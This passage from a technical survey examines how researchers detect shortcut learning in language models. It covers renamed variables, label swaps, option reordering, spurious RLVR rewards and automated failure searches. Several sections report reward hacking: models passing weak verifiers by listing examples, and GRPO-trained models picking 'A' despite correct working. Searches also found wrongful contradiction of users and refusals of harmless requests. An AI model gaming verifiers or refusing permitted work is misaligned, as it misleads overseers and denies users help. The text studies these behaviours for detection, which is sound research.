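Corrupted text is unnatural, and models may react to that rather than to the missing information. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned the same label to 87% of the MNLI items, up from 52%. By raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance. The researchers corrected for the skew towards one label by subtracting each label's average score over all items before choosing the highest, which raised the figure to 49%. About a third of the apparent loss therefore came from a general preference for one label.

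MNLI may have been so much easier to solve without nouns because the models had seen its items during pretraining and recognised them from fragments, or because its hypotheses contain cues, such as the negation words that often accompany contradictions. For the two OLMo 3 models, the researchers searched for matching runs of 13 words in a public collection of training text close to the one the models had used. They found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round there but only 21% of MNLI's, the opposite of what we would expect if memorisation were the reason. Items whose premises were found also lost about as much accuracy as the rest. Of 80 such comparisons, 7 showed a reliable difference, and not all in the same direction.

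To test for shortcuts, the researchers trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis, and it labelled 54.3% of the MNLI items correctly. Removing the nouns reduced OLMo 3 32B's accuracy by 7.5 points less on the items the classifier got right than on the others. Keeping only nouns and verbs, which also deletes "not", "no" and "never", instead reduced accuracy more on those items than on the others. Two other open models showed the same pattern, but the commercially hosted models mostly did not.

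The most convincing test used 368 new items with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, so no tested model could have memorised them. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid its known cues. Volunteers labelled every item, and the researchers used only those whose labels matched the intended one. Without nouns, the eight language models kept 50% to 75% on the MNLI-style items and 37% to 57% on the cue-free ones. With only nouns and verbs left, the order reversed in all seven models tested, which kept 42% to 59% on the MNLI-style items and 62% to 74% on the cue-free ones.

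A cue carried by function words can explain this reversal on new items, but memorisation can't. The case against memorisation is weaker for the original MNLI items, because the hosted models' training data are secret. However, most of the new items have a label from only one volunteer, and the cue-free hypotheses are longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues. The noun test alone separates the two styles only slightly for some models (53% against 49% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro).

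These results are stronger evidence about MNLI than about how the models treat normal text. When the nouns are removed, a model has little to use except the cues, which it may ignore when the sentences are complete. All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the intact cue-free items, so they can make the inference without those cues.

Models can also stay accurate after a perturbation without relying on a cue. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from yes-or-no questions about biomedicine. On a measure that ignores a general preference for "yes", the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the models were most likely using their knowledge of biomedicine.

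### Renaming objects

Variable names are often arbitrary, so a program can replace them without changing the structure of a problem. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) renamed the variables in 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The new names were descriptive, unrelated, misleading or garbled. In one problem, the volume $V$ became "surfacearea" in the misleading version and "mnbvcxza" in the garbled one. A program rejected any name already in use, because giving two quantities the same name would change the problem. The same edit can be used to test models that look for security flaws in code, because consistently renaming a program's variables doesn't change its behaviour.

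Across 18 models, the descriptive names made almost no difference and the other three kinds lowered accuracy slightly. A volume called "surfacearea" would also confuse human readers, so even these small losses may not come from a shortcut. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers changed the setting and the answer but kept the plan of the proof. Some of that loss may have occurred because the new problems were harder. In their main example, the original answer is a simple square-root expression and the new one is the root of a cubic equation.

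### Isomorphic Perturbation Testing

In Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, Helff and colleagues let the model answer once and then check that answer against two versions of the task, one of which uses new names. The model never sees the new names, so the test avoids unnatural prompts.

In the train-sorting task, suppose train 0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train 1 has a blue car and is westbound. The first check, extensional verification, tests only whether an answer gives these trains the right labels, so the rule that trains with red cars are eastbound passes, and so does a list of the labels. The second check, isomorphic verification, uses a program to rename the trains and cars but keeps properties such as colour. Train 0 becomes t1, which still has a red car and is still eastbound. The rule still works, but the list fails because it refers to trains that no longer exist.

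In general, a task is $\mathcal{T} = (B, E^+, E^-)$, where $B$ describes the trains, $E^+$ contains the eastbound examples and $E^-$ the westbound ones. An answer $H$ solves the task if, together with $B$, it implies every example in $E^+$ and none in $E^-$. With $\Phi$ as a one-to-one renaming of the objects, the definition is

$$H \text{ is a reward shortcut} \iff H \text{ solves } \mathcal{T} \text{ but not } \mathcal{T}^{\Phi}$$

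*Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that whether a verifier has accepted a false positive depends on what the designer meant to reward. Here the instructions ask for a rule that captures the underlying pattern, so accepting a list is a mistake. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) similarly uses perturbations to test verifiers, by changing the meaning of a correct answer. If the verifier still accepts the changed answer, that proves a false positive without a human judge.

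Both checks use the same answer, so random variation between samples can't cause the difference. The method also catches disguised lists, such as one GPT-5 answer written as a rule that required the train to contain one of several individually named cars. It would miss a list that identified each train by a full description of its cars, because such a list still works after renaming, so the counts are best read as a minimum.

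Helff and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of complexity. GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort (the breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83). The share of tasks it solved properly also rose with effort, from about 55% to 80%, which left fewer tasks where it could take a shortcut. Among the tasks it failed to solve, it took no shortcuts at low effort, but did so on about 10% at medium effort and about 40% at high effort.

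Shortcuts were also far more common on complex tasks, with 40 across all models in the first ten levels and 458 in the last ten. GPT-5-nano accounts for nearly three quarters of the total, so the size of this trend depends heavily on one model. GPT-5-mini shows the same trend, with about 70% of its high-effort shortcuts in the hardest quarter of the tasks.

The paired training runs, which differed only in their verifier, give evidence about the cause. Both started from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and lasted about 500 steps. The researchers scored both models with both verifiers throughout. In the run that rewarded extensional correctness, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The extensional score then kept rising while the isomorphic score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the run that used the isomorphic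 verifier for its reward, the gap stayed near zero.

### Is the failure specific to RLVR?

Helff and colleagues describe the shortcuts as specific to models trained with RLVR, and they found none in the models they classify as trained without it. The table shows some of their results. The share of tasks solved is an average over four difficulty tiers and counts only answers that pass the isomorphic check.

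| Model | RLVR | Tasks solved | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Answers with valid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumed | 82% | 4 | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | Presumed | 80% | 83 | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | Presumed | 55% | 0 | 98% |
| GPT-5-nano | Presumed | 47% | 368 | 99% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Yes | 39% | 13 | 98% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Yes | 45% | 0 | 98% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Yes | 12% | 0 | 95% |
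| Ministral 3 14B | No | 47% | 0 | 50% |
| GPT-4o | Presumed not | 32% | 0 | 100% |

Two of the three Olmo models took no shortcuts after RLVR training, so this training doesn't always produce them. Olmo 3.1, which had more RLVR training, took 13. That fits the idea that longer optimisation against a weak verifier encourages shortcuts, although this is one comparison with a small count.

The zeros in the last two rows are hard to interpret. Half of Ministral's answers were not valid rules and could not pass either check. Nearly all the valid ones were correct, so shortcuts were possible on only about 3% of the tasks. GPT-4o is a better comparison because it gave valid but wrong answers to about two thirds of the tasks, and none was a passing list. But GPT-4o differs from the GPT-5 models in age, training data and how much it writes. It used 0.3 million tokens on the whole benchmark, while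 GPT-5-mini used 13.1 million at high effort. At low effort, GPT-5-mini used 1.2 million and also took no shortcuts. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI trained all its models.

The two training runs are much better evidence because only the verifier differed. They show that RLVR with a weak verifier can teach a model to list examples. Both runs used RLVR, so they can't rule out that other methods would do the same. The missing comparison is supervised fine-tuning on answers the weak verifier accepted. Those answers would include lists, so there is good reason to expect the same shortcut. The evidence also comes from one kind of task, sorting trains, and one training run per verifier.

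### Searching for unknown cues

All of these tests check for a cue that researchers already suspect the model might be using. Murray and colleagues looked for cues that nobody had suspected. They use the term "chunky post-training" to describe how developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate sets, each meant to teach one behaviour. A model can then associate the behaviour with some accidental feature of the set.

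Their search tool, SURF, begins with a description of an unwanted behaviour, such as contradicting a user who is right. It also needs a list of prompt features, like "the query is in Russian", which the researchers extracted from Tülu 3's training prompts. SURF picks up to five features at random, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. The model under test responds, and another language model scores the response from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the unwanted behaviour. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each feature $a$ the weight

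$$w(a) = \sum_{j} s_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

where $s_j$ is the score of kept prompt $j$ and $A_j$ is the set of features that went into it. Features that appear in many high-scoring prompts are more likely to be chosen in the next round. A run typically tries about 360 prompts per round for up to 20 rounds.

The search found failures in every model the researchers tested. Of the 75 prompts it returned for each model and behaviour, 52% made Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradict the user, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. For refusals of harmless requests, 100% of the prompts caused the failure in GPT-5.1 and 1% did in Opus 4.5. These percentages don't measure failure rates in ordinary use, because the search selects prompts that cause failures. The researchers also rephrased the most effective prompts 20 times each and sampled 100 responses to every version. Most kinds of failure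 still occurred in tens of per cent of cases, so they were not due only to the original wording.

One of the oddest concerned simple sums. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Haiku 4.5 replied "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The researchers then tried many versions of a similar question, 20 times each. Haiku rejected "Is 2+5=7?" every time and "Is (2+5)=7?" never. They could find no clear pattern in the formatting or grammar, so they had a reliable failure without an identified cue. (Their list includes "Is 2+5≠7?", to which "no" is the right answer. Even here, an edit had changed what the model ought to say.)

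When the training data are public, a second tool called TURF searches them for the cause of an unwanted behaviour. It finds the 1,000 training responses most similar to that behaviour and counts the features their prompts share. Tülu 3, for example, tended to write unrequested code when a prompt used formal language. Of the 1,000 matches for code-heavy responses, 831 came from prompts with very formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

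Such counts can only suggest a cause, so Murray and colleagues tested one case by retraining. About 250 training examples paired a question about when someone invented something they hadn't, such as James Watt and the airplane, with a response that corrected the mistake. Tülu 3 had learned to deny true claims in the same format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Models trained with fewer of these examples, or with added examples of true claims, denied true claims less often but still rejected over 90% of the false ones. This is good evidence that the data caused the behavior, at least under supervised fine-tuning, since the retraining left out the later stages. Among the Tülu 3 behaviors that the researchers tracked through DPO and RLVR, some grew stronger and others weaker, but they generally persisted.

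### Why passing does not exclude other cues

Suppose a model chooses A whenever a question contains LaTeX and solves every other question correctly. It passes a test that shuffles the options of plain questions, and one that adds LaTeX to questions whose correct answer is A. It fails only on conflict items, which contain LaTeX and have a correct answer other than A. To find such shortcuts with perturbations, a tester has to try combinations of features. Thirty yes-or-no features form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and nobody has a complete list of features.

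An automated search such as SURF can test more cases, but it too can look only for behaviours that someone has described, and it builds its prompts from features of one model's training data. SURF found few cases of unwanted mathematical reasoning. Murray and colleagues say that the models may handle this better or that the search may have worked less well. They also tested only single exchanges. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions its Claude models receive, greatly reduced the failures, so results can change with the surrounding text.

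Testers can easily miss even a known failure by wording the prompt slightly differently. Haiku rejected the sum every time it was asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never in 20 trials of "Is it true that 2+5=7?".

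## What does swapping labels reveal?

"Label swap" can mean three procedures. A tester may change the letter or word that stands for each class and state the new meaning in the prompt. A tester may instead keep the names and build a test set in which the cue appears with the opposite class. Trainers may also change the labels or rewards during training and see what the model learns.

Suppose trainers fine-tune a model to label film reviews A for positive and B for negative. By accident, 95% of the positive reviews in the training data mention popcorn, but only 5% of the negative ones do. One conflict item is the negative review "The popcorn was the best part of a dull evening". With the original letters, a model that follows the intended rule answers B, while one that takes popcorn as a sign of a positive review answers A.

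Now the tester swaps the letters and writes in the prompt that A means negative and B means positive. The correct answer becomes A. The table shows how four imaginary models would label this review.

| What the model does | Original letters | Exchanged letters |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the sentiment and reads the prompt | B (right) | A (right) |
| Judges the sentiment but keeps the old letters | B (right) | B (wrong) |
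| Takes popcorn to mean "positive" and reads the prompt | A (wrong) | B (wrong) |
| Answers A whenever popcorn appears | A (wrong) | A (right) |

The last model gives correct answers after the swap only by accident. Swapping the letters is therefore a good test of whether the model uses their meanings, but a poor test of whether it relies on the popcorn cue.

Reversing the cue shows directly whether a model relies on the word "popcorn". The letters keep their meaning, but in the new test set "popcorn" appears in 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones. A model that judges sentiment keeps its accuracy, while one that looks only for "popcorn" falls from 95% to 5%.

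Changing the training labels helps show where an ability came from. If the trainers swap every label before training, a model that learns the task from the labels will call the negative popcorn review positive, as it does all negative reviews. A model that uses the popcorn shortcut will call it negative, because most reviews that mention popcorn now carry that label. If the trainers assign labels at random, neither sentiment nor popcorn predicts them, so accuracy should not rise. If it does, the model did not learn the task from the labels. It may, for instance, have seen these reviews and their ratings during pretraining.

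### Fixed output habits

A model that does badly after the letters are swapped may still distinguish positive reviews from negative ones accurately. Throughout fine-tuning, A meant positive, so the model could reach a low loss without using the definition in the prompt. It learned to answer B for every negative review, regardless of how the prompt defines the letters. The card-game models that kept counting a king as 10 had the same problem.

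On a two-class task, a score far below 50% points to this habit rather than an inability to do the task. A model that judges 95% of reviews correctly but always uses the old letters scores 5% after the swap. A score near 50% is again ambiguous.

The best control is to ask about the same reviews using labels that never appeared as answers in training, such as X and Y. If the model is right with X and Y but wrong with the swapped letters, it can judge the reviews and use definitions, so the old letters are causing the failure. If it also fails with X and Y but does well with the original letters, it can judge the reviews but probably doesn't use definitions in general. Running the same prompts on the base model shows whether fine-tuning caused the failure.

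A plain preference for one letter is a different matter, and testers can cancel it. For models without fine-tuning, Matton and colleagues scored every input under both assignments of the letters and averaged the two probabilities for each class. Let $z$ be the log-odds that the content gives to a class and $b$ the extra log-odds that the model gives to the letter A. The average is

$$\bar p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(z+b) + \sigma(z-b)\right]$$

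where $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. This average is above 0.5 exactly when $z$ is above zero, however large $b$ is, so the letter preference cannot decide the answer. The same averaging would hide a habit of keeping the old letters. Such a model gives the positive class a probability of $p$ under one assignment and $1-p$ under the other, which averages to 0.5. A tester who is looking for the habit should therefore report the two assignments separately.

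Letters make better class names than words for this test, because words already have meanings. Mueller, Krone and colleagues gave a model extra training on sentences paired with descriptive labels such as "book flight" (*Label Semantic Aware Pre-training for Few-shot Text Classification*, 2022). The model then outperformed earlier methods at learning new classification tasks from a few examples, but only matched them when examples were plentiful. A model told that "positive" now means negative has to override both the word's ordinary meaning and anything it learned in fine-tuning, so a failure could come from either.

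### Centaur and its instructions

The best-known dispute over whether a fine-tuned model reads its instructions concerns Centaur, a model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2025. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, as *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes, and fine-tuned it on more than 10 million choices people made in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of participants who were not in its training data and also did well on unfamiliar tasks. Its developers saw this as a step towards a unified model of human cognition.

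Each input to Centaur has two parts. The instructions explain the task and the keys, such as pressing I to plant a tree and J to reject it. The transcript then lists what the participant saw, pressed and earned in each round. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed the crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still predicted choices much better than the psychologists' own models. But Centaur might have inferred the task from the rest of the text.

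Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered Centaur's prompts in three ways on the four tasks where it fitted human behaviour best. In one condition they deleted the instructions and kept the transcript. In another they kept only the sequence of keys pressed. In the third they kept the transcript but replaced the instructions with an order to "always output the character J", regardless of the rest of the text.

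They measured fit by the negative log-likelihood of each human choice, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability Centaur gave to the key the person pressed. A model that followed the misleading instruction and put 99% of its probability on J would have a loss of about 4.6 each time the person pressed the other of two keys, compared with 0.69 for giving each key equal probability. Following the instruction would therefore have ruined Centaur's fit, but this did not happen. With the misleading instruction, and also with no instructions, Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks and better than Llama without the fine-tuning on two. When only the keys were left in the prompt, it still beat the cognitive models on two tasks.

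Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses. The misleading order is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the transcript still contained the participant's real choices. Once it showed the participant pressing another key, the participant was clearly not following the order, and a good predictor of human behaviour should then disregard it. Centaur was trained to predict people, so obeying the order is not obviously the intended rule.

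The condition with only the keys is harder to dismiss, because it removed everything about the task. But people do tend to repeat responses, and a model trained to predict their choices should use that tendency. Doing so counts as a shortcut only against the larger claim that Centaur captures how people think about trees and gardens.

Centaur also fitted human choices significantly better with its original input than under any of the three changes, so it does use the text. Liu and Ding suggest that familiarity may explain some of this, because the original input resembles Centaur's fine-tuning data. They ran the altered conditions only on Centaur, so it is unknown how the base model would have responded to the same instruction. They also did not test a true label swap, in which I would reject a tree, J would plant it, and the transcript would be changed to match. Such a swap would leave no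 conflict between the instructions and the participant's behaviour.

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's developers had not answered its questions about the critique by the time of publication. (The article gives the misleading instruction as "Please choose option A", but the instruction named option J. It also describes Centaur as still choosing the correct answers, but the measure was agreement with human choices, right or wrong.) Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, told Live Science that four tasks do not refute the wider programme but do shift the burden of proof, which seems about right.

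### Reversing the cue at test time

Setting a known cue's strength in training and then reversing the cue helps show how far it controls a model. Matton and colleagues did both with six open models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the model judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and the cue was the user's closing remark: "I think this solution is correct", "I think this solution is incorrect", or a statement that the user was unsure. The other was the biography task described earlier, with gender as the cue and only two occupations, attorney and paralegal.

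In the strongest setting, 95% of the incorrect solutions carried the "incorrect" remark, compared with 5% of the correct ones. Likewise, 95% of the attorneys in the training data were men, and 95% of the paralegals were women. The reversed test set swapped these proportions. The researchers report AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means the model ranks almost every pair in the wrong order. The results below are averages over the six models. The fine-tuned models learned to predict only the answer letter.

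| Model and test set | Mathematics | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded training, cue as in training | 0.964 | 0.992 |
| Confounded training, cue unrelated to the class | 0.583 | 0.793 |
| Confounded training, cue reversed | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Balanced training, cue reversed | 0.791 | 0.945 |
| No fine-tuning, cue reversed | 0.113 | 0.762 |

Both groups of confounded models appear excellent on the test set that matched the training data. On the set with an uninformative cue, the mathematics models appear to be poor graders. Only the reversed set shows that they follow the remark almost completely. A model that relied only on the remark would get 130 of the 2,600 reversed items right, or 5%, and the fine-tuned models averaged 6.4%.

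In the occupation task, a model that used only gender would also have scored about 5%, but the models averaged 38.6%. The log-odds account of cues fits this difference. A cue with a 95-to-5 split shifts the log-odds by $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$, so the content outweighs the cue only when it makes the right class more than 95% likely by itself. Biographies often contain evidence that clear, but solutions to mathematics problems seldom do, at least for models of this size, which graded only 71.5% of the solutions correctly even after balanced training.

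The base models, which serve as a control, scored 0.113 on the reversed mathematics set because they already tended to agree with the user before fine-tuning. Confounded training preserved this tendency, while balanced training largely removed it. The occupation results are better evidence that fine-tuning created a shortcut, since the base models scored 0.762 and the confounded models 0.378.

With a weaker 75-to-25 split, the reversed scores were 0.585 in mathematics and 0.837 for occupations. The researchers tested each model on the reverse of its own training split, so the test for the weaker cue was also milder, and the scores do not show exactly how the shortcut grows with the strength of the cue. They also trained each model with only one random seed.

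### Recovering the answer beneath the cue

The reversed set shows that a model follows the cue but not whether it could still do the task without it. Matton and colleagues developed counterfactual test-time augmentation as a repair, and it also helps with this question. An editor produces one version of the input for every value of the cue, for example a biography written about a man and the same one about a woman. (A program replaced the remarks in mathematics. Claude Opus rewrote the biographies, and Claude Sonnet checked them.) The model classifies each version, and the method averages the probabilities:

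$$f(x) = \sum_{c} w_c \, \sigma\!\left(\operatorname{logit} p^*(x) + \lambda(c)\right)$$

Here $p^*(x)$ is the content's probability and $\lambda(c)$ is the cue's shift, both from the earlier log-odds formula, and the weights $w_c$ add up to one. If the weights are fixed, the average rises whenever $p^*(x)$ rises. Ranking inputs by the average therefore gives the same order as a model without the shortcut would, although the averaged probabilities may be too high or too low.

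With equal weights, the confounded occupation models rose from 0.378 to 0.945, matching the score after balanced training. Evidently, they could still tell attorneys from paralegals, but gender had been overriding that ability. The mathematics models rose only to 0.676, compared with 0.791 after balanced training and 0.609 for the base models with the same averaging. Removing the cue's influence revealed some ability to grade solutions, but confounded training seems to have taught the models less about grading than balanced training did.

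Equal weights are not ideal for calibration. The best weight for a cue value is the probability that it accompanied such content in training, but a tester usually does not know that probability. One variant estimates it from the probability that the model assigns to each edited text. This worked well when fine-tuning had covered the input text as well as the answer, and it reached 0.745 in mathematics, above the 0.688 of the matching balanced models. Matton and colleagues suggest that the weights themselves carried information about the class, because the model assigned a higher probability to a text when the user's remark agreed with the solution. After training on the answer alone, the same variant reached only 0.814 on occupations, well below equal weights. Their final method, Select-CTTA, runs three checks that need no labels and uses equal weights if any of them fails.

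### Reading 19.4% against chance

Cao and colleagues compared ordinary supervised training with their own method, SART, on three synthetic two-class tasks, including the number-sum task described earlier. With ordinary training, accuracy on the conflict items averaged 19.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing but above the 0% that the shortcut alone would give. Accuracy was 3.2% on the sums, 28.6% on a task about financial rules and 26.4% on one about cause and effect.

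As with the sums alone, the shortcut does not fully explain the results, because the model averaged only 68.8% on items where the shortcut agreed with the true rule.

The training data also differ from the popcorn example. Cao and colleagues write that 70% of the training examples follow the shortcut rule and 30% the true rule. This seems to mean that the rule determines the label. If so, most training inputs on which the two rules disagree are mislabeled, and a model that fitted those labels as well as possible would always use the shortcut. Ordinary supervised training could hardly have found the true rule from such data, so its low score is weak evidence of how prone it is to shortcuts when the labels are accurate.

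SART had extra information in the form of 500 validation examples that all follow the true rule. It compares the gradient of each training example, meaning the direction in which that example would change the model's weights, with the gradient of the validation set. It gives example $s$ the score

$$S(s) = \max(0,\; 0.3 - A(s)) + \max(0,\; R(s) - 0.5)$$

where $A(s)$ is the cosine similarity between the two gradients and $R(s)$ is the share of the example's gradient that comes from the final answer instead of the reasoning before it. The example then counts with weight $e^{-3S(s)}$. If its gradient is unrelated to the validation gradient ($A = 0$) and 70% of it comes from the answer, the score is 0.5 and the weight about 0.22. SART also removes part of the gradient of suspect examples. Either step alone raised the score on conflict items to about 40%, and the two together raised it to 87.9%.

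That is a large gain, but the comparison omits the obvious alternative of adding the 500 correct examples to the training data. The paper's own search over settings also gives 74.2%, not 87.9%, for what appear to be the same settings. The model had only 3.2 million parameters, and the paper describes no pretraining, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuned language models.

### Random and incorrect rewards

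Under RLVR, changing the reward is the equivalent of changing the training labels. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math, a family of models specialised in mathematics, with rewards that were random, depended only on the format of the answer, or favoured incorrect answers. The models still improved considerably on standard benchmarks such as MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

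A random reward contains no information about which answers are right. Under GRPO, the advantages in a group add up to zero, so if a coin toss sets each reward, every answer has the same expected advantage of zero. Training therefore favours no answer on average, and any improvement must come from what the model had already learned or from side effects of the algorithm. Wu and colleagues argued, also in 2025, that Qwen2.5 had probably memorised the test problems during pretraining and that RLVR only made them easier to retrieve.

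In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such memorisation in several model families. They gave each model only the beginning of a benchmark problem and checked whether it could complete the text and still reach the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B showed signs of memorisation, but Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B did not.

They also followed the models' perplexity during training with incorrect rewards. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For an answer of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a prompt $x$, it is

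$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

When Qwen2.5-Math was trained for 150 steps with a reward that favoured wrong answers, its perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, but its perplexity on the problem and answer together rose. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose, as one would expect if a meaningless reward damages a model. This contrast is good evidence that Qwen2.5-Math had memorised the answers before this training.

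Yan and colleagues used LiveMathBench as a comparison because they consider it free of leaked problems. Qwen2.5-Math improved only slightly on it, and the answers' perplexity stayed high. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers attribute this small gain to better formatting and to abilities the model already had, so memorisation need not explain every improvement.

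It is less certain how much of the gain on MATH-500 it explains. For their closer tests, the researchers counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That assumes part of what they wanted to show, since an answer can also change from wrong to right because of formatting or random variation between samples. In one experiment, the base model scored 78% on the "leaked" MATH-500 questions, which is hard to explain if they were chosen because it got them wrong.

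In a more direct test, the researchers weakened the internal units they associated with retrieving memorised answers, but only on prompts that a detector flagged as likely to be leaked. The detector flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and the model then lost 19 of its correct answers. Those 19 successes probably depended on memory. The other 109 answers stayed correct, perhaps because the intervention was mild, because the memories were also stored elsewhere, or because some of the answers never depended on memory. The detector flagged no LiveMathBench questions, so the unchanged score there shows that the detector is selective, but not how the intervention would affect ordinary reasoning.

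A run with random rewards is a useful control for any claim that RLVR taught a model something. If correct rewards raise accuracy by 20 points and random rewards raise it by 15, at most about 5 points can come from the rewards being correct. The control needs a model family that is unlikely to have memorised the benchmark. On a contaminated benchmark, a model can recover the right answers under almost any reward, including one that penalises them.

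## What does reversing order reveal?

Changing the order of the answer options is the most direct way to catch a model that always chooses A. Testers also reorder the two sentences of an inference problem, the premises of an argument and the sections of a document. Reordering affects the correct answer differently in each case, so testers have to work out the correct answer for the new order before counting errors.

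| What the tester reorders | What should happen to the correct answer | What a failure may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options | The text stays the same and the letter moves with it | A preference for a position or a letter |
| The two sentences of an inference problem | "Contradiction" stays, "neutral" usually stays, "entailment" usually changes | Reliance on words in one of the sentences |
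| Premises of an argument | It stays the same | Reliance on the order of the premises |
| Sections of a document | It stays the same if the label describes the whole document | Reliance on whatever comes early or late |

Reversing the options from ABC to CBA leaves B in the middle, so a model that always picks the middle option gives the same answer both times and its bias goes undetected. Rotating the options avoids this problem because every option then appears in every position.

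The sentence swap that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2018 is useful partly because it moves the cues. Paid workers had written the second sentence of each pair, often using words like "nobody" for contradictions and general words like "animal" for entailments. After the swap, those words are in the first sentence, where a model that learned to look for them in the second will miss them. Contradictions are the most informative pairs because the swap moves the cue without changing the label. On these pairs, InferSent's score fell from 85.9% to 68.2%, while the score of KIM, a model with extra information about how words are related, fell only from 84.5% to 79.6%.

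Entailment pairs are harder to interpret. Both models lost about 80 points on them, as Wang and colleagues expected of a model that has learned the direction of an inference. But a much simpler model, given only averaged word vectors, lost 78 points. A shortcut based on general words in the second sentence would produce the same drop.

Reordering premises should not change a model's answer, since a conclusion that follows from a set of statements follows from them in any order. Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues (2025), in *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, tested fine-tuned models on problems that need at most three inference steps. Shuffling the premises, or just repeating some of them, caused errors. Ariyani and colleagues chose such short problems so that the test could not contain anything fundamentally different from the training data, so unfamiliar difficulty probably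 doesn't explain the errors. The errors show that the models are sensitive to how the premises are presented, but they are not enough to identify a particular cue.

### Training on answers that are always A

Mishra and colleagues used the order of options both to create a shortcut and to detect it. Their always-A questions come from the GSM8K collection, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote the wrong options, based on common mistakes. A second training set differs only in that the correct option is spread over all four positions, so models trained on it serve as matched controls.

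The researchers trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families with GRPO, using three random seeds (7, 42 and 123). They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct option in random positions. The reward had one part for using the required format and another for choosing the correct letter. Neither part measured whether the working was correct or whether it supported the chosen letter.

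Training had three stages. The models first answered with a letter alone, then gave a letter followed by their reasoning, and finally reasoned before giving the letter. In the first two stages, the models had to choose an answer before writing any reasoning, which probably encouraged the "choose A" shortcut. The controls went through the same stages, so the stages alone can't explain the difference between the two groups. But models trained only in the final format might have relied on the shortcut less.

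After balanced training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 82% of the test questions correctly and chose A on 26%. After always-A training, it answered 31% correctly and chose A on 94%. Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy fell from about 67% to 26%, while its share of A answers rose from 33% to 99%.

These accuracies are about as high as they could be with so many A answers. If A is correct on a quarter of the questions, a model that chooses A 94% of the time can get at most 31% right, made up of the 25% where A is correct and the 6% where it chooses another letter. When Llama chose another letter, it was apparently almost always right, which suggests that it could still solve at least some of the problems.

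The preference for A appeared during training and was not just a bias of the base models. It appeared at different speeds across models and seeds. Some models, including the larger Qwen2.5 ones, kept their high accuracy and seldom defaulted to A. Size alone can't explain this, because Llama 3.1 8B was the second-largest model in the experiment. The larger Qwen models may already have solved nearly all the training problems, so the shortcut would have added little reward. Mishra and colleagues did not test this explanation.

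They also studied only one cue, which was perfectly reliable in training, and did not use SFT to train any models on the same data. Their results show that GRPO can teach a position shortcut, but not that it does so more readily than other methods.

### Correct working, wrong letter

In one test question, the model must find how much more juice box C costs than juice box B. After always-A training, Qwen2.5 3B correctly calculated prices of $11 and $9 and a difference of $2. Option D was 2, but the model answered A, which was 3. Mishra and colleagues use the term "reasoning-answer decoupling" for cases like this, where the model works out the right answer but selects a wrong option, usually A.

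The researchers measured how often this happened in two ways. They used a numeric check to compare the last number in the working with the correct result, and they used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether the working supported the right solution. Each rate is the share of all test questions on which the working was right but the chosen option was wrong. The table shows average rates for seven of the ten models. "Recovered" models had 200 further training steps, with the correct answers spread over all four positions.

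| Model | Numeric: control | Numeric: always-A | Numeric: recovered | Judge: control | Judge: always-A | Judge: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.002 | 0.286 | 0.178 | 0.114 | 0.427 | 0.254 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.000 | 0.193 | 0.000 | 0.057 | 0.659 | 0.007 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.002 | 0.044 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.101 | 0.012 |
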